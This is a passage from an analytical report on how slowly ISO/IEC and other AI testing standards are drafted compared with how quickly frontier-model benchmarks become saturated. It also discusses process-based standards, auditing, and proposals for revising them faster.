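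### How many tests fit into one standard

JTC 1's old rules allowed up to 36 months for drafting and 60 before the first automatic review, and the slow path to a second edition took about 107. Dividing each period by the lifetime of a test gives the number of generations of tests that fit into it:

| Lifetime of one test | Drafting (36 months) | First review (60 months) | Second edition (107 months) |
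|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (METR's extension) | 11 | 18 | 33 |
| 13 months (the median) | 2.8 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| 18 months (SWE-bench Verified) | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 52 months (MMLU) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

A test that was new when the committee started would be nearly two generations out of date at publication if it had the median lifetime, but would have more than a year left if it lasted as long as MMLU.

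The top row's figure is too high, because no evaluator has replaced a whole suite every three months. The division also assumes that a new test is ready on the day the old one fails, but often it isn't. METR published its update with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026, more than six months after its warning. Adding those six months to the suite's 14 gives a cycle of 20 months, so 1.8 generations would fit into the drafting period rather than 2.6. METR took even longer, from February to the end of November, to pilot a replacement for its trial with programmers. These gaps reduce the number of generations, but during a gap a committee has no good test to name.

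ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. A committee that started writing a standard around ARC-AGI-2 at its launch and took 36 months would publish in March 2028, about a year after ARC-AGI-4's planned launch.

Even the early steps of a standard can take longer than a benchmark recommendation lasts. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro on 23 February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in a post 135 days later. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates that post to 8 July. If a committee had put a proposal to the vote on the day of the recommendation, a 12-week ballot and at least eight weeks for comments on a first draft would have taken at least 140 days, even if the draft had been ready as soon as the ballot closed. The committee would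 still have been collecting comments when OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

### Three imaginary standards

Suppose three committees started writing standards for testing frontier models, one each in January 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each took the full 36 months and wrote the leading method of the day into its standard. This example illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence of what a real committee would have done.

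The old rules required an enquiry draft 12 months before the publication deadline. That left a committee two years to replace the methods it started with.

| Start | Best practice at the start | Best practice at the enquiry draft | Leading practice at publication | First automatic review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Question sets such as MMLU | January 2024: exams, probing by outside experts, first uplift trials | January 2025: agentic tasks such as SWE-bench Verified | 2030 |
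| January 2023 | HELM's identical prompts for many models | January 2025: agentic tasks such as SWE-bench Verified | January 2026: time horizons, with elicitation for each model | 2031 |
| January 2024 | Probing by outside experts, first uplift trials | January 2026: time horizons on METR's enlarged suite | January 2027, judging by December 2026: risk reports and embedded assessors | 2032 |

The first standard would have faced the largest change of method. A committee that kept its original plan would have published instructions for scoring single answers to fixed questions when developers were comparing models on how well they repaired software. A more alert committee could have added expert probing and uplift trials by the enquiry draft. It would probably still have left out scaffolds and token limits, since agentic testing had barely begun in January 2024.

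The second committee could have named SWE-bench Verified in its enquiry draft, when the benchmark was five months old and models still failed many of its problems. The standard would have come out in January 2026, one month before OpenAI, which had made the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it.

The test named in the third standard would become unreliable for the strongest models before the standard was published. METR released its enlarged suite in January 2026, just in time for the enquiry draft, but warned in May that it no longer trusted the suite for those models. The enquiry vote lasts 12 weeks, so the warning would have come shortly after it closed. The committee could still have changed the text while answering comments, but a large change might have needed another vote and an extension. Without a change, the standard would come out eight months after METR's warning.

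At its first automatic review, each text would describe methods at least six years old, counting from its enquiry draft, or eight years old if the committee had never updated its original plan.

### Are the tests in the table typical?

Benchmarks enter this table partly because someone well known declared them finished, and those that remain useful get no such announcement. In Akhtar and colleagues' less selective survey of 60 benchmarks, only 54.5% of those more than five years old were saturated. That roughly suggests a typical lifetime of about 60 months, more than four times the table's median. At that rate, only 0.6 of a generation would fit into the drafting period and 1.8 into the slow path to a second edition.

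The figure of 60 months is probably too high for the tests that matter most in this comparison, partly because the survey may have missed some that developers dropped early. A committee looking for the best available practice would also probably choose a popular test, and popular tests may stop being useful sooner because they attract the most effort from developers.

When a test counts as finished also depends on who decides. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists results on 484 of its 500 problems. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026, the same month OpenAI abandoned it. If the rule required every leading user to abandon a test, SWE-bench Verified would still be in use after 28 months.

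Other errors make the measured lifetimes too long. Announcements come after a benchmark has failed, sometimes long after. Critics on the forum LessWrong were objecting to SWE-Bench Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted there, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the problems were unsolvable. GPQA Diamond has no end date, although it no longer separates the best models very well.

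### Weaker models and longer-lived methods

A test that no longer separates the strongest models can still show that a weaker one lacks an ability. ARC Prize runs a yearly competition for open-source programs that can run offline. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Frontier models had saturated the same test by the end of that year, but the competition's winner did not reach 91.25% until December 2026. For these programs, ARC-AGI-2 stayed useful for about 21 months, compared with 12 for frontier models.

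Most organisations that follow AI standards don't build frontier models. A bank checking a small model that it runs on its own computers could still learn something from a test from two generations ago. The short lifetimes apply only to standards meant for the strongest models or for products that use them.

Methods also tend to last longer than the test items used with them. METR still used time horizons in November 2026, 20 months after it introduced them, but with new and longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian criticised the formula in October but still recommended reading time horizons together with plots that show how well the measure works, especially as researchers add longer tasks. Uplift trials on biological threats have been in use even longer, about 35 months so far, and ARC Prize's standard set-up still follows HELM's principle of equal conditions.

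But a method can become less reliable while people keep using it. In March 2026 METR reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices as the suite saturated. When it corrected a modeling mistake that month, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. A written description of the method could have stayed the same while its results for the best models became steadily less trustworthy.

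METR's trial with programmers stopped working as a method after only seven months. METR called the design "now unreliable" once programmers were refusing to work without AI. Harder tasks would not have fixed this, and the trial could never have run out of tasks, because they came from the programmers' own projects.

### The most favourable case for standards

A committee need not wait for its first review. A generous calculation would combine JTC 1's 18-month track, the two years that ISO/IEC 27000 once took between editions and the 60-month lifetime for tests:

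| Assumptions | Lifetime of a test | Drafting | Time between editions | Tests per drafting period | Tests per edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median test, slow committee | 13 months | 36 months | 107 months | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Long-lived test, slow committee | 60 months | 36 months | 107 months | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Median test, quick committee | 13 months | 18 months | 24 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Long-lived test, quick committee | 60 months | 18 months | 24 months | 0.3 | 0.4 |

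If the committee works quickly and tests are long-lived, the gap disappears, because the committee would publish two or three editions during the life of one test. If only one of these favourable assumptions holds, the gap narrows, but nearly two generations of tests would still pass between editions.

Publishing an existing text as a Publicly Available Specification could be faster than any of these, since the eight-week ballot is shorter than METR's 99-day extension. But the group that wrote the text may have spent a long time on it.

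AI standards so far give little reason to assume that a committee will work quickly, since ISO/IEC 27090 took at least 45 months and EN 18286 took 41. Even ISO/IEC 27000 did not maintain its two-year pace. A test would have to last at least 41 months to remain current throughout a project as long as EN 18286. Only ARC-AGI-1 and MMLU have lasted that long, and both date from 2020 or earlier. GPQA Diamond will reach that age in April 2027 if no leading user has stopped using it by then.

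## Do standards have to fix testing methods that go out of date?

Standards don't have to prescribe testing methods that go out of date, and ISO and IEC's AI testing standards mostly avoid doing so. The three imaginary committees each built a standard around the leading test of the day. SC 42, JTC 1's subcommittee for AI, has published or drafted at least five real documents on testing, and none of them requires a particular set of questions or tasks. These documents still go out of date, but less obviously, because their drafters had to make assumptions about who trains a model and what a test looks like.

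### Rules for comparing classifiers

ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), is a Technical Specification and the most specific of the five. A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as honest and fraudulent payments. TS 4213 defines measures of how well a classifier does this and lists statistical tests for comparing two classifiers. It therefore fixes a method, but its users supply their own data.

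A program's score can depend heavily on the measure used. If 10 of a bank's 1,000 payments are fraudulent, a program that labels every payment legitimate is useless but has an accuracy of 99%. TS 4213 also defines the F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of frauds the program catches, FP the number of legitimate payments it flags, and FN the number of frauds it misses. The useless program catches no frauds, so its F1 score is zero.

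The statistical tests have not gone out of date. An evaluator could still use the McNemar test, for example, to compare two frontier models. It uses only the items on which the models disagree. Suppose two models attempt the same 500 programming problems. The first solves 20 that the second fails, and the second solves 10 that the first fails, so the first leads by two percentage points. The test statistic is (20 − 10)²/(20 + 10), or 3.33. This gives a P value of about 0.07, meaning that two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time.

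The rules about data have aged less well. ISO/IEC requires evaluators to use the same test data for every model they compare, with no overlap between test and training data. A company that trains its own classifier can prevent overlap by splitting its data before training. Someone who tests another company's frontier model usually can't see the training data. Even OpenAI had to infer from models' answers that the models had seen some of SWE-bench Verified. The rule against overlap is still right in principle, but many evaluators could not prove they had followed it.

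The document also defines evaluation as comparing a model's predictions with the correct labels. That definition fits MMLU, where every question has one correct letter, but it fits poorly when an agent works for hours on a task with many acceptable results.

SC 42 chose to revise TS 4213 before the three-year review of a Technical Specification was due. A catalogue record shows that ISO/IEC had marked it for revision by May 2024, less than 19 months after publication. According to ISO/IEC's project record, its replacement, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, reached the enquiry stage on 29 May 2026, when the original was 43 months old. The new text adds programs that predict numbers, group similar items or recommend products, but not programs that write text or use tools. That choice may be sensible, since many organisations still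 run these older kinds of system, but it shows that a revision can leave a standard as far from frontier models as before.

### Choosing tests by risk

ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), or TS 42119-2, fixes a process. Organisations must follow the procedures and produce the documents that an older series of software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, lays down. They choose their tests in four steps:

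1. They list what could go wrong with the system.
2. They estimate how likely each problem is and how severe its consequences would be.
3. They combine the two estimates into a level of exposure and rank the risks.
4. For each risk that testing can reduce, they choose suitable tests.

A hospital might worry that a diagnostic program works badly for older patients. It could check whether the training data include enough older patients, then test the finished program on their records. A different organisation following the same four steps would choose an agentic task or an uplift trial, so the steps would have worked in 2022 and still work now.

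TS 42119-2 can also stay current because it cites the older testing standards without an edition year. Under ISO's conventions, the latest edition then applies. TS 4213, by contrast, cites the 2022 editions of two other documents. An undated reference keeps a requirement up to date without a vote on the text that contains it, although someone still has to revise the cited document.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 calls it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically once a system is in use, but this advice suits frontier models badly. Repeating the tests can reveal that a system has become less accurate as its surroundings change. However, if a supplier replaces the underlying model with a stronger one every few months, the initial tests may soon be too easy. They also won't cover dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test for in the first model.

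ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), or TS 25058, fixes even less. It leaves out exact measurements and thresholds because these vary from system to system. It lists qualities to check, such as correctness and ease of learning, and offers a choice of methods for some of them. One method is metamorphic testing, in which the evaluator checks how the output changes when the input does. For example, a credit-scoring program should not lower an applicant's score because their income rises. The evaluator can check this without knowing the correct score.

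Another method, expert panel review of the results, has become more relevant since 2024, now that METR has people grade tasks that a program can't. The advice to keep training and test data apart has the same problem as the rule in TS 4213. ISO/IEC had marked TS 25058 for revision by July 2025, 18 months after publication.

The fourth document, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025), is a draft numbered 42119-3. It covers mathematical proofs that a system has some property, simulations such as virtual streets for self-driving cars, and evaluation, which includes benchmarking. The drafters do not prescribe one approach for every system. They include HELM in their list of abbreviations and discuss benchmarking in an "informative" annex, meaning it contains no requirements.

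MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops benchmarks, reports that 42119-2 and 42119-3 both cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. The requirements still make sense if an example becomes obsolete, but readers may take the example as a recommendation. A citation also has some value to the cited organisation. MLCommons announced under a prominent heading that its benchmarks were now in ISO standards, and it is helping to write the next document in the series.

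Although 42119-3 leaves the choice of test open, it took 39 months to reach a second final draft. ISO/IEC registered the project in November 2022, under a different number. An eight-week vote on the first final draft ended in September 2025, and the text went back to the committee the following month. The second final draft is dated 6 February 2026 in ISO/IEC's record.

### A draft standard for language models

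The fifth document, 42119-8, comes closest to the tests that developers run on frontier models. The proposal for ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* describes 42119-2 and 42119-3 as high-level guidance that doesn't explain how to assess a language model. The new document would cover benchmarking and red teaming, in which people or other models write prompts to find a system's weaknesses. The two methods complement each other because benchmarks test for something chosen in advance, while red teaming can find problems that nobody expected.

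The proposal calls for a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that would explain what an assessment needs to cover without setting numbers such as a minimum prompt count. This is reasonable, since a hundred prompts might be plenty for a program that summarises invoices and far too few for a frontier model.

The project's scope may go out of date sooner than its method. It covers systems that take in and produce text, and attacks that work through prompts, but not attacks such as corrupting the training data. This suits a chatbot, but an agent that edits files and runs commands can do damage that an evaluator would miss by reading only its replies. The project began on 12 September 2025, six months after METR published its time horizons for agents. If it takes 36 months, it will finish in September 2028.

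Singapore made the proposal, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), and SC 42 considered it at a meeting in Singapore in April 2026. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended. They could still widen the proposal's scope or start a separate document on agents, but either would take time.

### Who decides which method is current?

These documents support the main reply to the worry about pace, which is that a standard can tell developers to use a current method, record what they did and justify their choice, without naming the method. If a committee had written such a rule in 2022, developers could have followed it first with question sets and later with agentic tasks, without needing a new edition each time a benchmark became saturated.

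Auditors may disagree about whether a developer has followed a rule that doesn't name a benchmark. Suppose an auditor visited a company in March 2026 and found it testing programming ability with SWE-bench Verified. The auditor could defend either passing or failing the company, because OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark the month before but Epoch AI was still using it. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one. If the standard had named the benchmark, the answer would have been clear, but the test might have been worthless.

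If a standard uses open wording such as "state of the art", the developer chooses the testing method, rather than countries voting on it in a committee. An auditor, a regulator or a judge may later have to decide whether that choice was good enough, and they may know much less about testing frontier models than the developer does.

A process standard can be easy to audit and still allow poor tests. A developer could list cyberattacks as a serious risk, test for them with a written exam that its model is likely to fail, and file every document that TS 42119-2 requires. An auditor who checked only the paperwork would find nothing missing. The requirement to choose an "appropriate" way to deal with each risk should prevent this, but "appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "state of the art".

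SC 42 and ISO's conformity assessment committee are also developing ISO/IEC 42007, which gives guidance on designing certification and inspection schemes for AI. *International Standards on AI*, an overview from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), lists 3 November 2026 as the deadline for national bodies to comment on the draft. Better schemes could make auditors more consistent, but someone still has to decide what counts as an adequate test for each scheme.

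A committee could reduce the problem by asking for facts that an auditor can check without expertise in the field. It could require the developer to report the best published score on each test, which would show whether the test is saturated. It could also require the developer to list the scaffolds it tried and give the date it last reviewed its choice of tests.

Certain events could also trigger a new review, such as a statement by a benchmark's maker that the benchmark no longer works. That rule would have settled the case in March 2026, because OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified. It would not have covered SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI made and OpenAI rejected. A wider trigger that included objections from any leading user would have covered both, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a leading user.

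### Guidance with shorter cycles

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also states aims and leaves the choice of test open. An appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, the international network of government institutes. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is correct for the test itself, external validity if the result also holds outside the test, and reproducibility if someone else can repeat it and get the same result.

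These aims have lasted better than most benchmarks. Evaluation awareness, for instance, threatens external validity, so a requirement for external validity already covers it. But the newest kinds of evidence, such as METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, fit the third aim, reproducibility, badly. A regulator that required all evidence to be reproducible would lose some of the most useful evidence available.

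Government institutes have written more detailed guidance than SC 42, and have written it faster. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft that the US institute released on 30 January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. The public had 60 days to comment.

The network moved at a similar speed. Its members reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST (2026). The finished guidance is dated 24 July 2026, a little over seven months later (Australian Government, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). It refers repeatedly to NIST's document and still links to the January draft, so NIST influenced international practice before it had a final text.

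NAAIMES gives the kind of practical detail that SC 42 tends to leave out. For elicitation, it suggests dividing a benchmark's items into three separate sets:

- two to five items to explore by hand
- 70% to 80% of the items for adjusting prompts and settings
- 20% to 30% for the result that the evaluator reports

The split makes the score less precise. A quarter of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about 50, and for a model that answers 90% correctly, the standard error rises from 2.1 percentage points on the full set to 4.2 on those 50. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of items matters more than the share. An evaluator can easily depart from this advice, but a compulsory standard with the same percentages could force evaluators to make small benchmarks nearly useless.

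Under the guidance, evaluators should also score every model's answers the same way, even when they adapt the prompts to each model. They should record whether the model's safeguards were on and report any remarks the model makes about being tested.

The network was quick partly because it chose a narrow subject. NAAIMES leaves out agentic tasks, human uplift trials, red teaming and tests of how a model tends to behave, which evaluators turned to when question sets were no longer enough. The institutes therefore agree on guidance for the oldest and best understood kind of test, but agree less about the newer ones. AISI says they plan to focus particularly on agents next.

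Another NIST draft, released for comment in August 2026, goes further towards specifying only a process. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)). A bank and a hospital could each design a test that suits them, but if every organisation does this, buyers will find it hard to compare different suppliers' results.

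The companies' own safety frameworks can change fastest, since no outsider has to agree. In these documents, a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) describes the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had by 2024. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) compares 2025 versions of all three, so each company had revised its framework at least once in roughly a year. This freedom lets a company add better tests quickly, but it also lets the company drop a test just as quickly when its model is about to fail it.

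### Proposals for combining speed and rigour

Ziosi and colleagues compared five companies' frameworks with ISO's standards on risk management. They found the frameworks more concrete, because companies name particular risks and set thresholds at which they must act. Some frameworks also provide for outside stress tests, which risk management standards rarely cover. But the companies often don't explain why they chose a threshold or how it relates to the likelihood and severity of harm. A reader who knows that Claude Opus 4.6 passed Anthropic's 100-fold threshold for speeding up a program still can't tell how much more likely a catastrophe has become.

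The ISO standards, by contrast, have clear definitions and a complete sequence of steps, which other industries have used for decades, but they are abstract and their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind. The Oxford team recommends keeping that structure and adding the companies' more specific practices. Companies would have to justify their thresholds, say what would make them update their procedures, and use other techniques alongside model evaluations. They would also decide in advance what each result could lead to, such as stronger safeguards or a halt to development.

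This would make open wording somewhat easier to audit. An outsider may not know whether a threshold is right, but they can check whether the company set it before the test and followed its plan afterwards. The study compares documents, so it can't show that companies with better frameworks manage their risks better.

Paskov and colleagues, most of them at RAND, warn that rigid standards could hold back a young field and might do more harm than good. They propose that a permanent EU taskforce of independent experts write the evaluation standards instead, and publish new ones about every twelve months, or sooner if experts raise an alert. The taskforce would also approve outside evaluators and audit evaluations. Tests have a median lifetime of 13 months, so a yearly edition would appear about once per generation of tests.

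The taskforce would also help with auditing, because the people who wrote an open requirement could explain how to apply it. Its independence would depend on where the EU put it. On the AI Act's scientific panel, its members would have to be independent of the industry. In the Act's advisory forum, company experts could join, and CEN's permanent seat there could help the taskforce's work reach ISO. The choice matters because many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work for companies that would have to follow the rules.

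Paskov and colleagues warn that the taskforce might not be able to match industry salaries and that the need for consensus could slow it down. Published standards might also reassure people that somebody is managing the risks when the tests are inadequate. Their alternatives include rules about the harm that AI systems cause instead of how developers test them, and public investment in shared testing equipment. Rules about harm would not go out of date when a benchmark does, but they are little use for preventing a catastrophe.

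The government institutes could do part of this work without a new body. They already test frontier models, and two of them maintain software for running evaluations. The proposal for 42119-8 cites their joint tests and this software as examples of current practice. The institutes could keep publishing detailed methods and change them often, and SC 42 could turn the parts that last into standards.

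However, their guidance represents fewer countries than an ISO standard does. China is not among the network's ten members, although IDM lists it among the countries at SC 42's April meeting. The institutes also answer to their own governments, and NIST says its centre will use the network to advocate for American interests. National bodies pursue their countries' interests in ISO too, but a larger group of countries can vote against them there.

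### What faster revision would cost

Frequent changes to tests make results harder to compare over time. GPT-5's time horizon rose when METR enlarged its suite, although the model was the same. A standard that changed its tests every year would cause a break like this each time. Evaluators could run both the old and new tests on several models to connect the results, but they would have to pay for both.

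Faster revision also gives outsiders less time to object. A committee that used the full 52 weeks ISO allows from the enquiry vote to publication could not publish every year, because it would have no time left to write. NIST's 60-day comment period was about three weeks shorter than an ISO enquiry vote. NIST also did not plan to publish the comments it received, whereas ISO committees must respond to each one. Large developers can probably read and answer a draft in a few weeks, but a consumer group with two staff may not be able to.

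Organisations that follow the standard would also pay more. If a standard had a three-year transition period, as NSF expected for ISO 9001, and changed every year, up to four editions could be in use at once, and customers would have to check which edition a certificate referred to. Paskov and colleagues add that extra procedures could discourage new evaluators from entering a field that is short of skilled people, and leave existing ones less time to try new methods.

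Most of these problems come from changing what people must do. A committee could keep its requirements stable for years if they covered things like recording the scaffold, keeping some test items separate and deciding in advance how to score cheating. It could list recommended tests separately and ask a maintenance agency or an institute to update the list every few months. As long as the list stayed voluntary, nobody would lose a certificate when a test was removed from it. But a developer could then use its own test, and an auditor would again have to decide whether that test was as good as the ones on the list.
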